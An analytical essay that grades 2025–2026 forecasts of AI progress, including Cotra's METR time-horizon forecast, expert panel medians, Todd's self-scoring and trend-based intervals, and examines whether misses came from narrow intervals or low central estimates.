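In January 2026, Cotra made ten yes-or-no forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about a 20% chance each, so she expected AI to manage about four of the first group and one of the second. By mid-August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, including solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, producing publishable mathematics. Cotra felt that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the count was still compatible with her probabilities.

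### Cotra's time horizon forecast

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as:

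chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon and a forecast of 6 hours for the 80% horizon could describe the same model.

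On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by December 31. Her median was 24 hours, and her 60% interval ran from 15 hours (20th percentile) to around 40 (80th percentile). The record at the time was just under five hours. She explained on Planned Obsolescence that the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she went higher because recent progress might have been faster. The fast version of the trend, three doublings in a year, would have brought the record to about 39 hours, close to the upper end of her interval.

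Within weeks, METR published a much higher time horizon estimate, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Aigazine reported the February 20 estimate as about 14.5 hours. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations on March 3, and two days later Cotra put the same model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if METR could measure it. When she called her earlier forecast much too conservative, she was making a new forecast. The record was still below the lower end of her original interval, so the original forecast could not yet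 be counted as a miss.

METR was also running out of tasks. In January it had increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But on May 8, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra's interval started at 15 hours, so nearly all of it was above what METR could measure reliably.

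METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

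If "about a work week" describes the 50% horizon and means 40 hours, the result is right at the upper end of Cotra's interval. Her median of 24 hours was almost certainly too low, but we need a more exact figure to tell whether the result fell inside her interval. Extrapolating with the doubling time gives conflicting answers. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February gives about 46 hours by GPT-6 Astra's launch in September, which is above the interval, while starting from the five-hour record of November 2025 gives about 30, which is inside it.

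METR could still report a longer horizon for a newer model before December 31, so a miss above the interval looks more likely than not, though it is not yet established.

### When the measurement is as uncertain as the forecast

Cotra's 60% interval runs from 15 to 40 hours, a factor of 2.7. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. After adjusting for the different confidence levels by treating both as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the measurement was still slightly more uncertain than the forecast.

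If the question asks for the figure METR reports, such a forecast is scored against METR's best estimate, regardless of the error bars. The forecaster should still have allowed for measurement error in advance. Suppose a forecaster judges the uncertainty about models' true horizons perfectly but forgets that METR's measurements add an equal amount of noise. The forecaster's 60% intervals will then contain only about 45% of the reported figures. A reader would conclude that the forecaster was overconfident about AI progress, when the mistake was trusting the measurements too much. The record is also the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to push it up.

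If a forecast is about the true horizon, a single estimate can't show for certain whether the forecast interval contained it. The forecast can instead get partial credit equal to the probability that the true value is inside the interval. For Opus 4.6, a rough calculation puts half of the probability on each side of 12 hours and stretches each side to match METR's 95% interval. That gives about a 60% chance that the true horizon was below 15 hours, a 32% chance that it was between 15 and 40, and an 8% chance that it was above 40. If this had been the final result of the year, Cotra's interval would have counted as about a third of a hit. Averaging the credits over many questions gives an estimate of coverage.

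Cotra's forecast mixes the two versions of the question. Her median was for the longest horizon METR would report, but she described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately and probably around 40 hours in reality. If METR ends the year with an estimate of 45 hours and very wide error bars, readers could reasonably disagree about whether her interval missed.

Partial credit also assumes that METR's error bars cover all the important errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of one omitted source, uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Including it widened the intervals for models' horizons by only 14%. But if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 40 hours could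 then be anything from about 17 to 92 hours, a range that covers nearly all of Cotra's interval and many values outside it. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn 40 hours into more than 50, clearly outside her interval.

This problem may be larger after November, because Faisal reports that most of the human times in METR's new set of tasks are estimates.

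A horizon in hours also depends on the statistical model used to estimate it, not only on the AI. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their horizon estimates also did better on proper scoring rules when tested on data held back from the fitting. This 2-to-30-minute range is far below the current record, so the finding matters more for the early part of the trend than for Cotra's interval.

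### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In the same January post, Cotra forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI then combined scores from 37 benchmarks on a single scale. The best score at the time was 154, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the best score had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. Her median for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly what the trend implied, and she gave no other percentiles.

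Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, that GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had then reached 174. Cotra had expected a gain of 15 points over the year, and the actual gain was already 20 with seven weeks left. She gave no interval, so it is unclear whether she would have considered 174 a mild or a large surprise.

The index has no natural units, and Epoch AI can add benchmarks to it, so a revised scale could produce an apparent miss. Epoch AI compared the 174 with the index's earlier trend, which suggests that it considers the old and new scores comparable, but some scores may still have changed. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's current score with the 154 that Cotra started from would test this directly. A revision would explain the whole miss only if it had raised the top scores by five points relative to January's scale, which is about a third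 of a year's progress.

Cotra also converted her index forecast into a FrontierMath score. She thought an index of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the original set of problems, but expected the actual score to be perhaps 80%, since progress usually slows near the maximum. The record was 94% by September, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that this model scored 97.6% on the hardest versions. Since no score can exceed 100%, Cotra's central estimate for the original problems will be 14 to 20 points too low. Changes to the index could not have caused this error, because it is measured in percentage scores on FrontierMath itself.

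### A panel overtaken while it was still answering

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

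On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast. The experts had expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours over the rest of the year, but it had risen by 1.6 hours in less than three weeks. Some panelists may have answered after seeing the new figure, so the medians of those who answered earlier could have been even lower.

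METR says that the trends for 50% and 80% horizons are very similar. If both double every 3.6 months, the record would have needed less than three more weeks to pass 3.5 hours, and it has almost certainly done so by now. The same panel's median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a model would have reached it in October 2026.

These comparisons test only central estimates, because the institute's summary gives no intervals for the year-end question. A panelist with a median of 3.4 hours might still turn out to be well calibrated if their 90th percentile was 15 hours, but probably not if it was 5.

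### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and has been on the institute's panel since August 2025, reviewed a wide range of forecasts, including his own. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. In his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were somewhat closer, and those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies.

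Most of Todd's evidence consists of central estimates. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an important open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These are large errors, but a median alone doesn't show how much probability the forecasters gave to faster progress. Todd did publish the probability he had given to such a result in his own version of the question, which was 7% by December 2027.

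His numerical forecasts are more useful because he gave intervals for them. He counts three results inside his intervals and two outside, and in both misses his forecast was much too slow. Under the rule for early scoring, the count should be different.

| Todd's forecast | Central estimate | Latest value in his review | His verdict | Status under the early-scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% | Outside | Miss above |
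| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% | Outside | Miss above |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Not stated | 5.7% | Inside | Hit |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours (about 5 to 9) | Not stated | Inside, on track | Open |
| AI companies' revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not stated | Inside | Open |

The record on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, had reached 53% by the end of 2025, a year before the date of Todd's forecast. The FrontierMath record had also passed his central estimate by then. Only one of his three hits has resolved, and it concerns how people use AI rather than a benchmark score. The other two could still become misses. If the record 80% time horizon had kept doubling every 3.6 months from METR's measurement in May, it would have passed nine hours in late October, so Todd may have underestimated progress there too.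 Revenue could fall, and he thinks his forecast for it may prove too high.

Two of Todd's benchmark intervals have resolved, and both missed. This record can't be compared with a nominal level, because his review doesn't give the probability he attached to the intervals. But neither miss was close. A result of 94% would be outside almost any interval published with a central estimate of 32%.

Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated the progress behind small gains in low scores. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds a few percentage points a year to a low score will therefore be far too low once the score starts to climb. Todd says he had corrected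 both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, but most of them have not resolved yet.

Other evidence from the autumn complicates his headline but doesn't change his scores. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters can underestimate benchmark scores without underestimating how well AI does ordinary work.

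### Which forecasts will test intervals?

Of these forecasts, Cotra's time horizon forecast is the only one for a benchmark in 2026 with both a published interval and a stated probability. She also gave a 60% interval of $60 billion to $300 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a median of $110 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion, well inside the interval. The top of that interval is five times the bottom, which makes it nearly twice as wide in relative terms as her time horizon interval. Her revenue forecast the year before had been far too low, and she evidently allowed for more uncertainty this time.

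The 2026 edition of AI Digest's survey will provide a larger test. It again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and adds a question about how much AI speeds up people's work. According to the AI Futures Project, it closed on January 25, almost four weeks before METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6. Everyone therefore answered before the year's first big jump in the time horizon record, whereas o3 was announced while the previous survey was still open. If enough respondents gave 80% intervals, as they did for 2025, it will be possible to check whether those intervals were wide enough for this year's results.

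## Do intervals computed from trends cover results better than human judgement?

Too few computed intervals have resolved to tell. Researchers have extrapolated curves fitted to past results, but they mostly published single numbers, or intervals for dates still to come. On three benchmarks, their central forecasts for the end of 2025 can be compared with the survey's median. The extrapolations were about as accurate on two and much less accurate on the third. Results are already well ahead of the best-known extrapolation, of METR's time horizons, and will probably fall outside its interval.

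### Predicting scores from release dates

David Owen's 2024 study *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to the computing power used to train each model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen could predict average performance across the tasks but not performance on individual ones. Averages are easier to predict because unrelated errors partly cancel. If 25 forecasts are each off by about 20 points in unrelated directions, their average is off by about 4.

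In February 2025, Pimpale's team forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench for January 2026. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's rating to its benchmark score. To forecast the score for a given date, they read the rating for that date off the line, then the score for that rating off the curve.

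The team had back-tested six such methods on older data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the scores of the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. On six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, the method they chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models of each period. A method that replaced the Chatbot Arena ratings with a general score computed from other benchmarks had a slightly smaller error of 8.2 points, but it needed data that was missing for many leading models. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave an error of 12.5 points.

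These errors are a poor guide to how far off a one-year forecast might be. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test periods lasted only two months. Also, none of the six benchmarks tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

An agent's score also depends heavily on the program that runs the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's own simple program and 62.2% with the best public one, so the team made two forecasts for that benchmark, 54% for simple programs and 87% for the best ones. Only the 87% forecast can be compared with the record.

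### How the curves compared with the survey

The respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast the same three benchmarks at almost the same time.

| Benchmark | Curve, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Record at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve and the survey median were both too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the curve was closer by 1 point, and both far too low on Cybench, where the curve was closer by 4 points. On RE-Bench, the survey median was almost exactly right and the curve was 0.4 too low.

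Pimpale's team fitted the RE-Bench forecast to METR's scores for eight models, the highest of which was 0.51, whereas the survey's respondents saw a record of about 0.6. METR had not made much effort to get the best performance out of the models, and the team warned that the forecast might be too low for this reason.

The team published no intervals for scores, so coverage can't be checked directly, but a reader could have built intervals from the back-test error of 9.5 points. Treating that error as the standard deviation of a bell curve gives a central 80% interval of about 75% to 99% for SWE-bench Verified, which contains the result, and 54% to 78% for Cybench, which doesn't. Scaling the error to 1.67, which the team took as the maximum score on RE-Bench, gives roughly 0.53 to 0.93, which doesn't contain the result either. Only one of the three intervals would have contained the result,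 compared with between 70% and 87% of the survey respondents' own 80% intervals, depending on the benchmark.

That comparison favours human judgement, but it rests on three results from one year and on intervals that nobody published. Intervals set from back-tests also risk being too narrow, because the three forecasts had a typical error of about 17 points (counting RE-Bench as a percentage of its maximum), nearly twice the error in the back-tests.

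One reason may be the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Nearly all of the models used to fit the curves came from a period when labs improved their models mainly by training them with more computing power. The team said that their forecasts didn't account for this change and might be too low. The forecasts were too low on two of the three benchmarks, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the team had also expected an underestimate.

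### Intervals for dates instead of scores

Pimpale's team published 95% intervals for when the record would reach a given score. To compute them, they refitted the curves to 10,000 random resamplings of the data and noted the date each refit predicted.

| Milestone | Central date | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Can miss only by being too early |
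| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Missed if a system got there in January to March 2026 |
| A score of 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Hit, unless a system got there before August 2025 |

The record on SWE-bench Verified was still 80.9% at the end of 2025, so no system had reached the 90% milestone before the interval began. The result can now fall outside the interval only if no system reaches 90% by September 2027. On Cybench, the record was still 8 points short of the milestone in December 2025, and the interval implied only a 2.5% chance that a system would reach it before April.

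The RE-Bench milestone came about a year before its central date, if the score of 1.13 on five of the seven tasks counts. The forecast interval probably contains that date, but an interval nearly eight years wide is too wide to help much with planning for 2026.

So at best, all three of the paper's 95% intervals contained the result. A forecaster whose intervals contained the result only 80% of the time would also get three out of three about half the time. The three dates came from one method and similar data, which makes them even weaker evidence.

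### METR's seven-month doubling

Time horizons gave forecasters a longer record to extrapolate than most benchmarks do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in a METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks to estimate horizons for 12 leading models released since 2019, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. In the revised version, which includes OpenAI's o3, the 50% horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

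They then extended the line to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The line reaches that point in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (Another passage of the paper puts the end in mid-2031.)

That forecast won't resolve for years, but the line also implies a horizon for every date before then. The table shows these implied horizons, calculated backwards from 167 hours in mid-2029 with a doubling every 207 days. METR's estimates for the first three models use its original tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 uses the larger set METR introduced in January 2026.

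| Model | Horizon on the line | METR's estimate | METR's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1.0 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.4 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.0 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.6 hours | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |

All four models were above the line, the last by a factor of more than four. Measurement error could explain the gap for any of the first three, because the line's value is inside METR's interval each time, but it can't easily explain the gap for Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues put o3's horizon at 110 minutes. Even with the fastest doubling time in their 95% interval, extrapolating from that horizon gives only about 6.3 hours for February 2026.

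The interval for the doubling time held up over the full period since 2019 but not over more recent periods. When METR recalculated the trend in January 2026, it got a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, comfortably inside the interval. It got 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, both well below the interval. The early models keep the long-run average steady even when recent progress is much faster, so a forecaster predicting next year's record needs the recent rate.

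Part of the change came from the tasks rather than the models. METR's larger set of tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. On the original tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Random resampling of the old tasks shows how much the trend might vary with similar tasks, but not how it might change when METR chooses new ones by somewhat different standards.

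The month-long horizon now looks likely to arrive before the interval begins in mid-2028. At the recent pace of a doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 167 hours, or a month of work, in about spring 2027. It would take until mid-2028 only if the doubling time after February 2026 averaged more than seven and a half months, about twice the recent doubling time. However, METR may struggle to tell when a model reaches a month-long horizon. The longest tasks in the original set took people about 30 hours, and it isn't clear that the tasks METR added in November can settle a forecast about a month of work.

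### The next model is harder to predict than the line

An interval for a fitted line shows how much the line would move if the researchers had drawn slightly different data. Individual results also scatter around the line. An interval for a new result has to allow for both, so it is wider. For a straight line fitted to n past results:

uncertainty of the line = s × √(1/n + d²/S)

uncertainty of a new result = s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

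Here s is the typical distance of results from the line, d is the time between the forecast date and the average date of the past results, and S is the sum of the squared times between each past result's date and that average. The second formula differs only in the 1 under its square root, which accounts for the scatter of the new result around the line.

Suppose a researcher fits a line to 12 results spread evenly over six years and forecasts one year beyond the last. The standard error is 0.68s for the line and 1.21s for a new result, where s is the standard deviation of results around the line. If the researcher publishes the line's 80% interval as a forecast of the next result, it will contain that result only about 54% of the time, even if the trend continues perfectly. Readers might then wrongly conclude that the trend had changed. Four years beyond the last result, the interval for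 a new result is only about a third wider than the line's, because by then most of the uncertainty comes from the slope.

Both papers computed intervals of the narrower type. Each resampling of the data gave a new curve and a new date for reaching the milestone, and the intervals describe the spread of those dates. They don't include the chance that one unusually good model reaches the milestone ahead of the trend. This omission matters less for Kwa's distant milestone than for a forecast of next year's record.

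Even the wider formula assumes that the trend continues, so applying the formulas more carefully can't correct for a change in the growth rate. Horizons that double every 207 days grow by a factor of about 3.4 in a year, while horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by a factor of 10. If progress switches from the first rate to the second, the trend line will be too low by a factor of about three after a year.

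Kwa and colleagues stated that their interval left out future changes in the trend. They attributed most of their uncertainty to such changes and to doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. They tried other curves and found that the exponential fitted best, explaining at least 96% of the variation. They had data on 12 models and reasonably thought that a more flexible curve would mostly fit noise. However, the exponential's close fit to past results didn't make the trend any more likely to continue.

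Kwa's team also expected training for agent tasks to speed up progress and limits on computing power to slow it. They thought AI would probably start to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up progress further. Horizons have probably reached that length by now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Kwa's team had therefore described a plausible reason for the interval to miss, but had not given it any probability when calculating the interval.

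### Someone still has to choose the trend

Computed forecasts also depend on human judgement, because a person decides which data to fit. Kwa's team could have fitted their trend to only the models from 2024 and 2025. That trend put much of the probability of reaching a month-long horizon in 2027, and some as early as late 2026, which looks much better today. They had little confidence in it because it was based on seven models, and relying on it would have looked like a mistake if the faster growth had proved temporary.

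In March 2025 Todd, who often hedged between the two rates, wrote down what to expect at the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Todd now judges about three of these informal predictions to be on track and three or four too slow.

The builders of trend models also revised their estimates. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cited METR's new tasks, the latest models and a closer look at the existing data. Both estimates were still longer than the 3.6 months that Faisal reported in November.

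A forum post, *METR time horizons*, had already estimated growth at about ten times a year after METR's January update, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It put growth before 2024 at about three times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but the slowdown had not appeared by November.

The statistical model can also affect how fast horizons seem to grow. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Most of that range lies between GPT-4's horizon, which they put at 4 minutes, and o1's, which Kwa's team put at 39. A small improvement in ability could therefore have lengthened the measured horizon a lot during 2023 and 2024, which may have exaggerated the speed-up in those years. This effect doesn't explain why horizons kept growing so quickly from 2 hours to 12.

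People without an explicit model may also be extrapolating from trends. Extending the record 80% horizon as of April 2026 at Kwa's long-run doubling time of 204 days would have given about 3.6 hours at the end of the year, nearly the same as the median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters.

The long-run trend put the 50% horizon at just under 20 hours. Cotra raised that to 24 and did slightly better than the trend, though the increase was almost certainly too small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, a simple trend rule beat most individuals across all subjects, but few of those questions concerned a quantity whose growth rate was about to double.

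Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe another choice that data haven't settled. People strongly disagree about to what extent horizons will grow faster than exponentially as labs put more resources into AI, and different answers can lead to vastly different forecasts. An interval that reflects this disagreement would have to combine those answers, using weights that someone chooses.

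### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario, so its numbers are points on a single imagined path. It came out in April 2025 alongside a timelines model that can generate many possible paths. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario by how fast the world was moving along its path. A pace of 1 means a quantity is on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means it is taking twice as long as in the scenario.

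Overall, quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. A simple average of all 15 gave 75%. In July 2026 the project raised its overall figure to about 75%.

The individual results differed a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose by only 2.5 points by mid-2025, to 74.5%, instead of the predicted 13.
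- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path that the project had originally drawn on its graph, which contained an error.

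The figure of 1.04 isn't evidence that the timelines model's intervals were well calibrated, because the project took the central path only from runs in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the scenario. The figure means that horizons grew about as fast as in those runs. Finding the result's percentile would require the horizons from all of the model's runs, including the slower ones. Todd also points out that the scenario showed what its authors thought was the most likely path, and that their median forecasts were later. A pace of 65% or 75% is therefore a smaller miss than it would be if the scenario were a median forecast.

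The pace could change again quickly. In November 2026, Lifland's team calculated that AI's acceleration of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right. In February, the project had graded different quantities and found AI's contribution to research behind schedule.

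## Did the misses come from narrow intervals or from low central estimates?

Forecasters made their intervals too narrow and their central estimates too low, but not always on the same benchmark. The Hypermind crowd missed MMLU in 2022 because its interval was too narrow to allow for a typical one-year error. Its central estimate was off by no more than that. MATH rose that year by far more than a typical error, in a single jump. Central estimates have been too low on average since then, but raising them all by the average error of 2022 would not have made the forecasts for the end of 2025 more accurate.

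### Shifting an interval or stretching it

For an interval that missed, two measurements help separate a low central estimate from a narrow interval. The first is how far the centre would have to move, at the original width, for the interval to reach the result. The second is how many times wider the interval would have to be with its original centre.

The Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH in June 2025 had a central estimate of 52% and a range of roughly 40% to 60%. The record by then was at least 94.8%, the score at which Barnett's question had resolved six months earlier. To include 94.8%, the interval would have had to move up by 35 points, with its centre at 87%, or be more than five times as wide. Widening it that much in both directions would have put its lower end at −12%, below the lowest possible score.

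Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1−p)), so 50% becomes 0, and scores close to 0% or 100% become large negative or positive numbers. A rise from 2% to 4%, from 50% to 67% or from 96% to 98% adds about 0.7 units. To include the actual result, the centre of the 2025 forecast would have had to be 2.5 units higher, at 93%, which would have taken extraordinary foresight in 2021. Alternatively, the interval would have had to be 8.7 times as wide, running from about 2% to 95%, which would have made the forecast nearly useless.

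### An ordinary error and an extraordinary one

In June 2022, the MATH and MMLU results were 1.94 and 0.44 units above the crowd's central estimates, respectively, but both were far into the upper tails of the crowd's forecasts.

The ends of the two intervals appear only in charts. For MATH, however, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecasters thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, so their 95th percentile was presumably below 20%. If it was exactly 20%, the interval would have included the actual score only if its centre had been 1.4 units higher, at 37% instead of 12.7%, or if it had been 3.6 times as wide. If the 95th percentile was lower, either change would have to be larger.

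There is no similar clue for MMLU. If the upper end was 65%, the interval would have needed to be only 1.3 times as wide to include the result, but if it was 60%, the interval would have needed to be 3.7 times as wide. The upper end must have been less than 0.44 units above the centre, because the result fell outside the interval.

We can judge whether 0.44 units is a large error by comparing it with the errors of other forecasts made about a year ahead. The table leaves out RE-Bench because its scores can exceed 1. The 2025 figures are the survey medians and results that Epoch AI reported.

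| Forecast | Central estimate | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH, 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| Hypermind, MMLU, 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.44 |
| Hypermind, Something Something v2, 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
| Hypermind, adversarial CIFAR-10, 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |
| Hypermind, MATH, 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | +0.25 |
| Hypermind, MMLU, 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | +0.88 |
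| Survey, SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Survey, Cybench, 2025 | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| Survey, OSWorld, 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| Survey, FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

Five of the other nine errors were larger than the 2022 error on MMLU. A result should land above a central 90% interval only one time in twenty, but the MMLU result did so with an error that forecasters exceed about half the time. This is strong evidence that the interval was too narrow, although Hypermind's cap on width may have contributed.

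The MATH interval was probably about as narrow, but widening it by a normal amount would still have left the result outside, since the error was nearly twice the next largest in the table. The central estimate was not obviously too low either. The day before Google announced Minerva, the record was still 6.9%, and the crowd's estimate was 0.67 units too high. The realistic possibilities were a score near 7% and a score several times higher, with little in between, and a narrow interval could not have covered both, wherever it was centred.

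Log-odds assume that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but guessing on MMLU yields 25%, and faulty questions can put a benchmark's real maximum below 100%. Rescaling the MMLU scores so that guessing counts as zero raises the 2022 error from 0.44 to 0.56. If the highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified were 92.5%, the survey's overestimate would be about 1.0 units instead of 0.55. Neither adjustment would bring any of these errors close to the one on MATH.

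The second MMLU miss, in 2023, was twice as large as the first and owed more to a low central estimate. Steinhardt had pointed out that a model combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would already score 74.2%. But raising the crowd's estimate to that score would have removed only a tenth of the error. The rest came from GPT-4 being much better than either model.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, and the record reached about 90%. Their interval would have had to move up by 2.0 units to include that result. Before the final stage they raised its upper end by about that much or more, which put the result inside. Their one miss among the final forecasts, on the Olympiad gold medal, was much smaller. If their forecast was a bell curve, making it 21% wider or moving it by about a third of a standard deviation would have been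 enough to include the result. But the three benchmark results were also well above the superforecasters' medians, so a low centre is the better explanation.

### Which causes fit the cases?

New methods explain the miss on MATH well. Further training on mathematical text contributed 1.7 units of Minerva's gain over PaLM, and majority voting contributed 0.7. In the 2025 survey, the FrontierMath forecasts that respondents made before OpenAI announced o3 missed by a similar 1.7 units after a new kind of model arrived.

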